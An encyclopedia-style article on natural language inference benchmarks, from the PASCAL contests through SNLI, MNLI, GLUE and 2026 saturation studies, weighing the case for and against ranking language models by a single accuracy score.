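# Accuracy leaderboards and language understanding: what a single score on natural language inference does and does not show

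## Natural language inference and how it came to be ranked by accuracy

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment (RTE), is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A program receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Researchers in natural language processing have used the task since the 1990s to test how well programs understand text. From 2005 onward they compared programs mainly by accuracy, the share of test items on which the program gives the answer the dataset counts as correct. In the late 2010s, leaderboards that publicly ranked models on a fixed test made accuracy scores the usual sign of progress. Critics object that high accuracy does not show whether a model can handle negation, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", pronouns or word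 order.

### The task and its labels

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated the task with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

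Anyone who accepts the premise must accept the first hypothesis, because dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. The second might be true, but the dogs could be fully grown and there may be no stick. The third cannot be true of the same dogs at the same moment. Some datasets use only two labels, grouping neutral and contradictory pairs as "not entailed".

"Follows" has a looser meaning in natural language inference than in logic. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes a strict definition from linguistics, under which sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every model in which A is true. A model is a formal description of one way things could be. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised the first RTE contest, set out a different standard in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual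 Entailment* (2005). Under their standard, a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text using ordinary background knowledge, even if the inference is very probable rather than certain. In one of their pairs, the text is about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. In theory he could have been badly wounded in the shooting and died the following year, but the gold label, meaning the answer that the dataset counts as correct, is True.

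Contradiction is also looser than it is in logic. A report that a boat sank in the Pacific and a report that a boat sank in the Atlantic can both be true, since there may have been two boats. They conflict only if the reader assumes that both describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that neither making this assumption nor dropping it works well in general. Without it, almost nothing except sweeping general statements would contradict anything else, but with it, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch.

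### The PASCAL challenges

Researchers in question answering, translation and summarization each judged their methods by the effect on their own application, which made the methods hard to compare. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini argued that all these applications face the same problem, because people can express a meaning in many ways and a program has to recognise it however it is worded. For example, to answer the question "What does Peugeot manufacture?" from a sentence about a visit to the company's renovated car factory, a program has to infer that Peugeot makes cars. A summarizer should likewise leave out any sentence that the rest of the summary already entails. The three researchers proposed textual entailment as a single task for testing this ability across applications, and ran the contest under PASCAL, a European research network.

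Annotators collected pairs in seven settings: information retrieval, comparable news articles, reading comprehension, question answering, information extraction, machine translation and paraphrasing. Half the pairs were True and half False. A second annotator judged each pair without seeing the context it came from, and agreed with the first on roughly 80% of them. The organisers discarded the rest, and one organiser then removed about another 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial. That left 567 pairs for development and 800 for the test.

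Scoring was simple. If a test has n items, and a system's label equals the gold label on c of them,

accuracy = c / n.

Accuracy gives every item the same weight, regardless of what is needed to answer it correctly. On an evenly split test, a program that always answers True scores 50%, and with 800 items, anything above 53.5% is better than chance at the usual 5% significance level. Sixteen groups submitted systems, five of which used logical provers, and overall accuracies fell between 50% and 60%. A decision tree that used only word overlap, run outside the contest, reached 56.8%, which was higher than most entrants scored.

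The organisers also split the results by setting. Pairs from comparable news articles were much easier than the others, with accuracies as high as 87%, and some systems scored above chance overall only because of these pairs. The organisers expected further progress to come from analysing performance by type of example and by entailment phenomenon.

PASCAL's contest became a series of eight rounds up to 2013. For the second, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues drew most of the examples from the output of working systems to make them more realistic, and received 23 submissions (*The Second PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, 2006).

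### SNLI and MNLI

The RTE datasets had fewer than a thousand training examples each, too few for neural networks. Bowman and colleagues therefore built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk read captions of photographs, without seeing the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced the three labels in equal numbers. It also eased the problem of the two boats, since workers could assume that the premise and hypothesis described the same scene.

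For about a tenth of the pairs, including the 10,000 in the test set, four more people each chose a label, making five votes with the writer's own. A label with at least three votes became the gold label. About 2% of the pairs had no such label, and the researchers left them out of the scoring. All five votes agreed on 58% of the pairs, and an individual annotator's label matched the gold label 89% of the time.

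Models soon came close to that figure. By 2017 a neural network called ESIM had reached 86.7% accuracy on SNLI, and Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, judged that SNLI left little room for comparing strong models. They attributed this to its use of image captions. Sentences that describe a visible scene are short and concrete, and rarely involve time, belief or words like "should", so a model could ignore these and lose almost no accuracy.

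Their replacement, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI, published in its final form in 2018), has 433,000 pairs. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. Crowd workers again wrote the hypotheses and voted on the labels, with nearly the same agreement as on SNLI. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The test set has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five, and a model receives a separate accuracy for each. ESIM trained on MNLI scored 72.3% on the matched half and 72.1% on the mismatched half. Always choosing the most frequent label would have given about 36%. The researchers put the unlabelled test data on the competition site Kaggle, in contests with no closing date.

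Williams and colleagues also gave a sharper argument for the task than the PASCAL organisers had. A translation program can fail because it does not understand the source sentence or because it writes badly in the target language, and the score does not separate the two. In NLI the output is one of three labels, so the only hard part is working out what the sentences mean. They wrote that this requires a model to handle quantifiers, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), tense, belief, modality and ambiguity. The argument assumes that there is no easier way to find the label, but later work found that there often was, because the pairs contained annotation artifacts, accidental patterns in the wording that reveal the label.

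### Test corpora and diagnostic suites

All of these datasets are test corpora, meaning that their items come from a source of text or from annotators, without control over how often each linguistic phenomenon appears. The builder of a diagnostic suite, an older kind of test, starts with a list of phenomena and constructs items for each, so that results can be reported separately for each phenomenon.

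The distinction was already familiar in the early 1990s, when the European Commission funded a project called Test Suites for Natural Language Processing (TSNLP). Two of its members, Oepen and Netter (1995), in *TSNLP*, drew up the comparison that later writers on NLI took over. As Poliak reports it, they claimed five advantages for suites:

- control over the data, so that an item can isolate one phenomenon in simple vocabulary;
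- systematic coverage of the phenomena on the list;
- non-redundant representation, where a corpus repeats common constructions many times over;
- negative data, that is, ill-formed items, which ordinary text seldom supplies;
- coherent annotation of every item.

In *TSNLP*, the project's overview, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues (1996) describe making negative items from well-formed ones by a single controlled change, such as turning "He saw the boy" into "He the boy saw". The finished suites had about 5,000 items each for English, French and German. When the aerospace company Aerospatiale, a partner in the project, ran the French items through a commercial grammar checker, it found that the checker handled agreement well but not complementation, the pattern of objects and clauses that a word requires. Developers can act on a result like this more easily than on a percentage.

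Nobody in the project wanted to give up corpora. Oepen and Netter described the two kinds of test as complementary, with suites building on corpora where possible. Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1994), in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing*, valued corpora because their phenomena are guaranteed to occur in real text, whereas some of the constructions in a suite may never do so. They also thought that suites worked much better for syntax than for meaning, because semantic phenomena are harder to characterise, often depend on context, and in many cases need a sequence of sentences to show up at all. That reservation applies directly to NLI, which is entirely about meaning. The first notable NLI test was nonetheless a suite, the FraCaS collection of about 350 hand-made problems from the same years. It was far too small to train a neural network on, and the contests that followed drew on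 corpora instead.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the human baselines

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) made inference part of a larger competition. It combined nine existing English datasets into the General Language Understanding Evaluation, with a website that scored and ranked submissions. Four of the nine tasks are inference tasks. Two of these are MNLI and a merger of several PASCAL datasets. The other two were made by recasting, which means automatically converting existing annotations into premise and hypothesis pairs. One started as questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the other as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The remaining five tasks cover grammatical acceptability, the sentiment of film reviews, and whether two sentences mean the same or nearly the same.

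The leaderboard ranked systems by the unweighted average of their scores on nine tasks. Where a task had two metrics, its score was their mean. Accuracy on inference made up four ninths of the result. The best initial baseline model averaged 70.0, with accuracy of about 74% on MNLI and 58.9% on the PASCAL data. On the pronoun puzzles, no baseline did better than always giving the more common answer. Wang and colleagues also supplied a small diagnostic set with items tagged by phenomenon, but it did not count toward the ranking.

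The average rose quickly. The best system had reached 83.9 by May 24, 2019, according to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). To see how much room was left for improvement, Nangia and Bowman paid crowd workers to do the nine tasks after brief instructions and 20 examples of each. The workers averaged 87.1 and beat the best system on six tasks. Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate of human performance, since the workers were not experts and had hardly practised. Before the end of the year, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that models had passed non-expert humans on GLUE, little more than a year after its introduction. It offered a harder set of tasks, still including the PASCAL data, in the same format and with a single overall score.

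SuperGLUE, which opened in May 2019, lasted somewhat longer. By early 2021, Microsoft's model DeBERTa led the leaderboard with a score of 90.3 against a human baseline of 89.8, according to the AI Index (2021), an annual survey of progress in AI. The survey noted that this was a lead on the average, which does not imply a lead on every task. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, wrote that the two benchmarks had come to be treated as a general marker of progress for the whole field.

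### Large language models and the rankings of 2026

Developers fine-tuned the systems at the top of GLUE, training them further on examples of each task. With large language models, users could instead describe a new task in a written prompt. Developers then largely stopped reporting NLI scores. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found only one report on the release of a major large language model that included an NLI score, the 2020 paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. That paper gave low results on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset designed to defeat the best models of the time.

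Madaan and colleagues tested whether the old NLI datasets had become useless by running six models from the Llama and Mistral families on five of them. With no worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on four of the five, but even one example helped a great deal. With several examples, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some datasets but stayed below 70% on ANLI. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. The datasets could therefore still be used to distinguish between models in 2024, and developers had stopped reporting results on them before they were saturated.

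General rankings in 2026 use other tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) draws 60 text benchmarks largely from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. These benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning, programming, factual reliability, long documents, several languages and tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Accuracy and similar averages over a fixed set of items remain common measures. Other measures include Elo ratings, which rank models by the outcomes of pairwise comparisons; pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds; and scores given by another model acting as judge.

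Akhtar and colleagues asked how many of the 60 could still separate the leading models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top scores lie so close together, near the highest level yet observed, that the differences could be noise. Their index compares the best score s₁ with the fifth best s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²),

where SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had at least 0.9.

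The count depends on how one estimates the noise. To keep a few very large benchmarks from having too much influence, the study calculates SE as if a test with n items had only √n. For example, if a test has 10,000 items and the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 89%, the study treats it as having 100 items, and S is about 0.95, which counts as very high saturation. With all 10,000 items in the formula, S would be about 0.005, in the lowest class. When the researchers recalculated S using the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same class. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

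Keeping a test private seems to do little to prevent saturation. GLUE's organisers kept some test labels private to make the contest fair, but in the 2026 sample, private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. The sample had only four private benchmarks, so this comparison is weak. Saturation can mean that models have mastered a task, or only that the test is too coarse to measure the remaining differences. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that a single accuracy score can hide variation across subskills.

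## The case for a single accuracy score

Researchers who defend broad accuracy tests argue that one score on a common test allows a fair comparison between methods, and that a good sample of items gives each linguistic phenomenon a sensible weight. They also argue that a ranking can be right even if nobody can say exactly what the scores measure.

### Comparison without a shared theory

The first PASCAL contest pitted logical provers against programs that relied on little more than word overlap. The entrants only had to accept the labels, and did not have to agree on what meaning is. A diagnostic suite requires more agreement in advance, because its builders have to decide which phenomena to include, where one ends and another begins, and how many items to give each.

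The approach is older than NLI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces it to a funding problem at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Early AI researchers promised to solve translation or object recognition within a few years or even months. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Such promises failed, and DARPA's staff needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted the Common Task Framework, in which all groups work on the same narrowly defined problem with public training data, and evaluators score their programs on data the groups have not seen. Funders could then judge a method by its results without judging the theory behind it.

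### Weighting phenomena by use

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If each item depends on one main phenomenon, then

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ,

where wᵢ is the share of items that depend on phenomenon i, and aᵢ is the model's accuracy on those items. If negation decides 2% of the items, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only two points. Defenders of broad tests see this as reasonable, provided that negation also decides about 2% of the cases the model will meet in use. A suite with 100 items for each of 50 phenomena has weights too, but they come from its builders.

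The PASCAL organisers took their weights from applications. The second contest covered question answering, information retrieval, information extraction and summarization, and each part of the dataset contained typical successes and failures of such applications, according to VideoLectures' *PASCAL Second Challenges Workshop, Venice 2006* (2006). But the weights were still rough. In the first contest, for example, the organisers had made half the pairs true and removed controversial ones. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* reports that by the sixth contest the organisers wanted datasets that reflected the natural distribution of entailment in a corpus.

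This argument is weaker for SNLI and MNLI. Their premises come from existing text, but crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, so the frequency of each phenomenon partly reflects what people think of when writing a sentence quickly for pay.

### Bowman and Dahl's criteria

Samuel Bowman, who had helped to build SNLI, MNLI and GLUE, and George Dahl of Google defended broad tests in detail in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They conceded that the existing tests were broken, because unreliable systems scored so highly on them that better systems had little room to show an improvement. They proposed four criteria for repairing the tests.

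Their main criterion is validity, meaning that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The items therefore have to cover the full range of words and constructions in the chosen kind of text, and be free enough of annotation artifacts that no system can get close to human accuracy by a shortcut. An improvement on a valid test should carry over to any other valid test of the same task and kind of language.

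Bowman and Dahl also ask for accurate and unambiguous labels, and for enough items to detect small differences. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes a twentieth of a system's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand items are usually enough to detect the first improvement, but the second takes about a hundred times as many. By their estimate, an NLI test with 500,000 items and ten annotations per item would cost over $1 million, even with fast workers paid $15 an hour. Their last criterion is that a test should favour systems without harmful social biases. One score cannot guarantee this, so they suggest reporting results from separate bias tests beside it. They believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria.

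Many researchers at the time preferred adversarial tests such as ANLI, whose builders keep the items that a chosen model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl object that a new model can do well on such a test by making different mistakes from the chosen model, even if it makes no fewer. If the chosen model handles negation well but fails on numbers, most items about negation disappear from the test, and a new model that is good with numbers and bad at negation gets a high score. The method can thus remove phenomena that a competent system must handle, because the chosen model already handles them. Bowman and Dahl still see a use for occasional adversarial competitions alongside a conventional test.

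Bowman and Dahl object to letting experts decide what a test covers. Experts tend to write items about phenomena their field already studies, so their tests can steer research toward familiar problems and miss others. Lists of required skills from outside the field might help, but they doubt that suitable lists exist for most tasks. They still value expert-built sets for diagnosing particular failures, so their objection is to replacing a broad test with a suite of these sets, and it allows using both.

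They also acknowledge that ordinary text seldom supplies ready-made pairs of premise and hypothesis, and that standard crowdsourcing produces many repetitive, easy items. They prefer to combine crowd workers, who provide breadth, with experts, who fill gaps or correct artifacts. The builders of OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset, had tried something similar on a small scale, for instance by paying writers a bonus for avoiding overused words and constructions.

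### Old failures and new models

Critics of accuracy scores often cite cases where a high-scoring model fails on simple sentences. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns that researchers keep citing such failures after better models have appeared. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that they could fool the systems of the day, but not people, by altering passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping answers. XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 69 on the same altered passages. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

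Studies of how models fail also tend to lag behind the models. Bowman took a random sample of ten such papers from a 2021 conference and found that none examined a model released after summer 2019. Five looked only at BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The lag can make a large difference. On SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa reached 96%.

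Low scores on adversarial tests need careful interpretation because if the builders keep only the items that one model gets wrong, that model scores 0% by construction, and similar models will also do badly. People also disagree about some labels, so someone could build a test on which a careful human scored 0%. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of capability. Some researchers had used results on ANLI, one such test, to argue that language models ignore negation.

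Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test's builders set out to trick it or a similar model. He considers hype a real problem too, but he worries that people who see a system working will stop trusting researchers who dismiss it, even when those researchers warn of real harm, and that society will be poorly prepared for stronger systems. His argument limits what an old model's failure can prove about a new one, but it gives no reason to assume, without testing, that the new model has overcome the failure.

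### Rankings and absolute scores

Freiesleben and Zezulka break the reasoning from a test score to a general ability into steps. A researcher first infers how a model would do on new items of the same kind, then how it would do on other tests of the task, and finally how good it is at the task. Each step needs its own assumptions. For the first, for example, the researcher must assume that the test items are a large enough random sample and that the developers did not fit the model to them.

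Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this scheme to ImageNet, the best-known test in image classification. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. In another study, 16 models ranked in almost exactly the same order on other image tests as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the evidence supports claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how good any of them is.

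The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on the same ground. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the method to splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking models on the rest. In an essay with the same title, he accepts the standard complaints, including gaming, the exploitation of artifacts and misleading comparisons with humans. He argues that benchmarks worked anyway because rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracies do not. His main example is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When researchers trained the leading ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

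*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds the same gap between rankings and scores for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. It measures separately whether the models' order and their scores stay similar when test conditions change. On all nine benchmarks, the scores were less reliable than the order. On several, adding tasks made the order more reliable, but the reliability of the scores stayed near zero. A stable ranking therefore does not support an announcement that a model has passed the human baseline, because that announcement compares a score with a fixed threshold.

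Rankings of language models may not be equally stable. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, objects that rankings hold only if all the models have the same training data. Hardt recognises the problem. Developers train large language models on huge collections of web text, and a weaker model may have had more practice on material like the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on the same examples before each test. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) and 24 benchmarks, including MNLI, ANLI and the PASCAL data. To compare the rankings from two benchmarks they used Kendall's τ:

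τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. Equal fine-tuning raised it to 0.76, or agreement on 88% of pairs. The NLI datasets agreed fairly well with each other from the start. Between MNLI and ANLI, τ rose from 0.63 to 0.88, and between MNLI and the PASCAL data from 0.78 to 0.83.

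The agreement is much weaker among models of similar size:

| Models compared | Average τ without fine-tuning | Average τ after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks agreed on which model was better in only about 64% of pairs, even after fine-tuning, where chance would give 50%. Much of the overall agreement therefore comes from larger models doing better across benchmarks. A general factor accounts for most of the differences in scores across the whole set of models, which Zhang and colleagues expected because the models differ mainly in how much computation was used to train them. Their method measures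 what a model can achieve after fine-tuning, which may differ from how well it works as released.

### NLI accuracy in large language models

Madaan and colleagues ran their six models on the five NLI tests without fine-tuning them. Three were Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three came from the Mistral family. All six were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each prompt listed the possible answers by letter, and the researchers took the model's most probable letter as its answer.

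The five tests were SNLI, MNLI, the hardest part of ANLI, HANS and αNLI. HANS is a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates so that shortcuts such as word overlap fail. In αNLI, a model chooses the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on every test except αNLI. On the other four, the first three or four examples brought most of the improvement, and the gains levelled off at around ten.

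On four of the tests, accuracy clearly separated the small models from the large ones in both families. The three Llama models had trained on the same amount of text, so the quantity of data doesn't explain the difference between them. The exception was αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter model was already close to the highest accuracy, at about 85%. The researchers also trained two new models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The larger one pulled ahead early on most tests. The smaller one never rose above chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS, so these three tests are of little use for tracking a small model early in its training.

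High scores could have come from contamination, the presence of test items in the training data. To check, Madaan and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens shared by the test and the training data, then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the items that had little or no overlap. They found almost no inflation in the scores. But they could check only the two models they had trained themselves, and almost every ANLI item shared some run of tokens with the training data, which left very few clean items for comparison. The check also cannot detect training on similar tasks that are worded differently, a problem that equal fine-tuning is meant to address.

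ANLI's builders selected items that earlier models got wrong, so the 70% ceiling on the test does not mean that the models could make only 70% of ordinary inferences. On MNLI, many of the largest model's remaining errors were on pairs that people also disagree about.

NLI accuracy can therefore rank models, at least when they differ greatly in size, but it does not show why one scores higher than another. A larger model might handle negation and quantifiers better, encode more knowledge about the world, or adapt more easily to the question format. The format clearly affects the scores, since a single worked example raised accuracy sharply and can hardly have taught the models anything about English.

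## The case against: one accuracy figure fits many different sets of abilities

The main objection to a single accuracy figure is that models with very different abilities can get the same score. A model that cannot identify who did what to whom can tie with one that can, if few test items depend on that ability. A model can also get much of its score from accidental clues in the wording, without comparing the two sentences.

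### How the objection developed

Amoia (2008) made an early version of this objection in the thesis *Linguistic-Based Computational Treatment of Textual Entailment Recognition*, while the PASCAL contests were still running. Amoia argued that the contest data did not label the type of inference, so it was unclear which parts of language the data covered. Amoia thought good evaluation resources were scarce mainly because of "the difficulty of defining the linguistic phenomena which are responsible for inference". Amoia also criticised the data for its complicated newspaper sentences and for a notion of entailment so loose that many items were hard to judge.

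*A Test Suite for Inference Involving Adjectives* (Amoia and Gardent, 2008) describes a suite of about 3,000 sentence pairs that covers only adjectives. A red table is a table, a counterfeit diamond is not a diamond, and an alleged murderer may or may not be a murderer. A program that treated all three adjectives alike would probably lose very little accuracy on newspaper text, where few adjectives behave like "counterfeit".

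Others soon made similar complaints. Sammons, Vydiswaran and Roth (2010) argued in *Ask not what Textual Entailment can do for You* that one label per item was not enough to evaluate a system. Bentivogli, Cabrio and colleagues, including the contest's co-founder Ido Dagan, wrote in *Building Textual Entailment Specialized Data Sets* that developers might build a component for one type of inference and find no measurable effect on the contest data, because that type was rare and seldom occurred on its own.

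In *Inference is Everything*, White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) applied the objection to SNLI. They wrote that researchers were competing for the highest score, but that this "does not lead to an understanding of which linguistic properties are better captured" by the winning system. They still considered accuracy on SNLI informative, but no longer sufficient for further progress.

In the 2020 survey, Poliak extended their argument to the large NLI datasets. Poliak wrote that a single accuracy score measures how often a model judges entailment correctly but "does not illuminate how well NLP models capture different semantic phenomena", and recommended that researchers use datasets built around specific phenomena.

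### Two models with the same score

The objection rests on the same weighted average that defenders of broad tests rely on. If each item depends on exactly one phenomenon, overall accuracy A is the sum of share times score, wᵢaᵢ, over all phenomena. Critics point out that a leaderboard gives only A, from which nobody can recover the separate scores. Consider an invented test of 1,000 items and two invented models:

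| Phenomenon | Items | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 600 | 95% (570 correct) | 90% (540 correct) |
| Negation | 250 | 90% (225) | 88% (220) |
| Quantifiers | 100 | 70% (70) | 70% (70) |
| Swapped subject and object | 50 | 10% (5) | 80% (40) |
| All items | 1,000 | 87.0% (870) | 87.0% (870) |

Model X gets almost every item wrong where the hypothesis swaps the subject and object of the premise, as in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". It gets 35 fewer of these items right than Model Y, but 30 more on word substitution and 5 more on negation, so their totals are equal. A model that answered "entailment" whenever both sentences contained the same words could easily score as low as 10% on the swapped items, which is worse than guessing.

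The two models would tie on a leaderboard, but Model Y would be much safer for checking summaries of court reports, where it matters who sued whom.

### What a high score guarantees

Overall accuracy does put some limits on the separate scores. Let e = 1 − A be the overall error rate. A model cannot make more errors on one phenomenon than it makes on the whole test, so for any phenomenon i

wᵢ(1 − aᵢ) ≤ e, and therefore aᵢ ≥ 1 − e / wᵢ.

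This minimum is above zero only if the phenomenon's share of the test is larger than the overall error rate, which is 13% in the example. Word substitution makes up 60% of the items, so any model with 87.0% accuracy must get at least 78.3% of them right. For negation, with a share of 25%, the minimum is 48%. Quantifiers and swapped subjects have shares of 10% and 5%, so the minimum for both is zero. A model could get all 100 quantifier items wrong, or all 50 swapped items, and still score 87.0%. It could not get both sets entirely wrong, because that would be 150 errors and the score allows only 130.

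Even a minimum above zero may be no better than chance, since guessing among three equally common labels gets a third of the items right. The minimum exceeds a third only if the phenomenon's share of the test items is more than one and a half times the error rate, which means more than 19.5% in this example.

An overall score must be extremely high to guarantee good performance on a rare phenomenon. If a phenomenon makes up 5% of the test, guaranteeing at least 80% accuracy on it requires an overall accuracy of 99%. Individual annotators matched SNLI's gold labels only 89% of the time.

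The formula describes the worst case, where all the errors fall on one phenomenon. Real models may spread their errors more evenly, and a model that improves on one phenomenon may improve on the others too. The arithmetic therefore proves only that models with equal scores could have very different abilities. Researchers later examined 100 versions of BERT to see whether real models with equal scores differ this much.

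### Items that involve several phenomena

Real items often depend on more than one phenomenon. Bentivogli and colleagues give an example from the fifth PASCAL contest, in which the text mentions "British writer Doris Lessing, recipient of the 2007 Nobel Prize in Literature", and the hypothesis is that Doris Lessing won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2007. They count four steps between the two:

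- the phrase after the comma describes Lessing, so she is the recipient;
- a recipient of a prize received it;
- to receive a prize is to win it;
- "the 2007 Nobel Prize" is the Nobel Prize in 2007.

When items overlap like this, the shares add up to more than 100%, and the weighted sum no longer equals overall accuracy. The minimum still holds if wᵢ is the share of items that involve phenomenon i at all, because the errors on those items cannot exceed the errors on the whole test.

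However, the separate scores become harder to interpret. A program that handles each of the four steps correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right only about 81% of the time. Its errors would count against all four phenomena, even though it is good at each.

Correct answers can be misleading too. In another pair from the contest, the text calls Felipe Calderón Mexico's new president, and the hypothesis calls him the outgoing President of Mexico. Bentivogli and colleagues list three relevant phenomena, but only the opposition between "new" and "outgoing" creates the contradiction. A program that compared only these two words would get credit for all three. To avoid this, the researchers split such items by hand into simpler pairs with one phenomenon each.

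### White and colleagues' experiment

White and colleagues wanted test sets that isolated specific linguistic phenomena, as the FraCaS suite did in the 1990s, but were large enough to train neural networks. Because experts could not write hundreds of thousands of items by hand, the researchers recast three existing collections of annotations into premise and hypothesis pairs. Others later extended this method to much larger collections.

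The first collection concerned semantic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event. Annotators had read sentences such as "The antibody killed the virus" and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the antibody caused the killing, was aware of it, changed location during it and so on. White and colleagues used each sentence as a premise and turned each question about it into a hypothesis, such as "The antibody caused the killing to happen". They labelled the resulting 154,607 pairs "entailed" if the rating was 4 or 5 and "not entailed" if it was lower.

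For paraphrase, White and colleagues used sentences in which earlier researchers had automatically replaced a word with a possible synonym. Crowd workers had rated how well each new sentence kept the original meaning. "So our work must continue" entails "So our labor must continue", but "Friday had beautiful weather" does not entail "Friday had beautiful forecast". White and colleagues dropped the pairs with middling ratings, which left 154,605 pairs.

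The pronoun set is far smaller, with 3,661 pairs built from sentences such as "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen". Replacing "it" with "the bee" gives an entailed hypothesis, and replacing "it" with "the flower" gives one that is not entailed.

One annotator checked 100 pairs from each set and 100 from SNLI. The labels were correct for 98% of the pronoun pairs, 94% of the semantic-role pairs, 91% of the SNLI pairs and 85% of the paraphrase pairs.

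White and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the best single neural network from the original SNLI paper on each of the four datasets. They merged SNLI's neutral and contradictory test items into "not entailed" to match the other sets. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always giving the more common label in the dataset.

| Test set | Majority-label baseline | Model trained on SNLI | Model trained on the same set |
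|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 66.6% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrase | 56.6% | 62.0% | 80.5% |
| Semantic roles | 65.2% | 57.6% | 80.6% |
| Pronouns | 50.0% | 48.8% | 49.5% |

The SNLI-trained model beat the baseline by almost 19 points on SNLI but by only about 5 on paraphrase. On semantic roles it did worse than a program that always answered "not entailed", and on pronouns it did no better than chance. Nobody could have predicted these differences from its 85.3% accuracy on SNLI.

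White and colleagues also checked a random sample of 100 SNLI items and found none that required working out what a pronoun referred to. This suggests that such items make up less than about 3% of the dataset. The model's error rate was 14.7%, so it could have failed on every one of them without any visible effect on its score.

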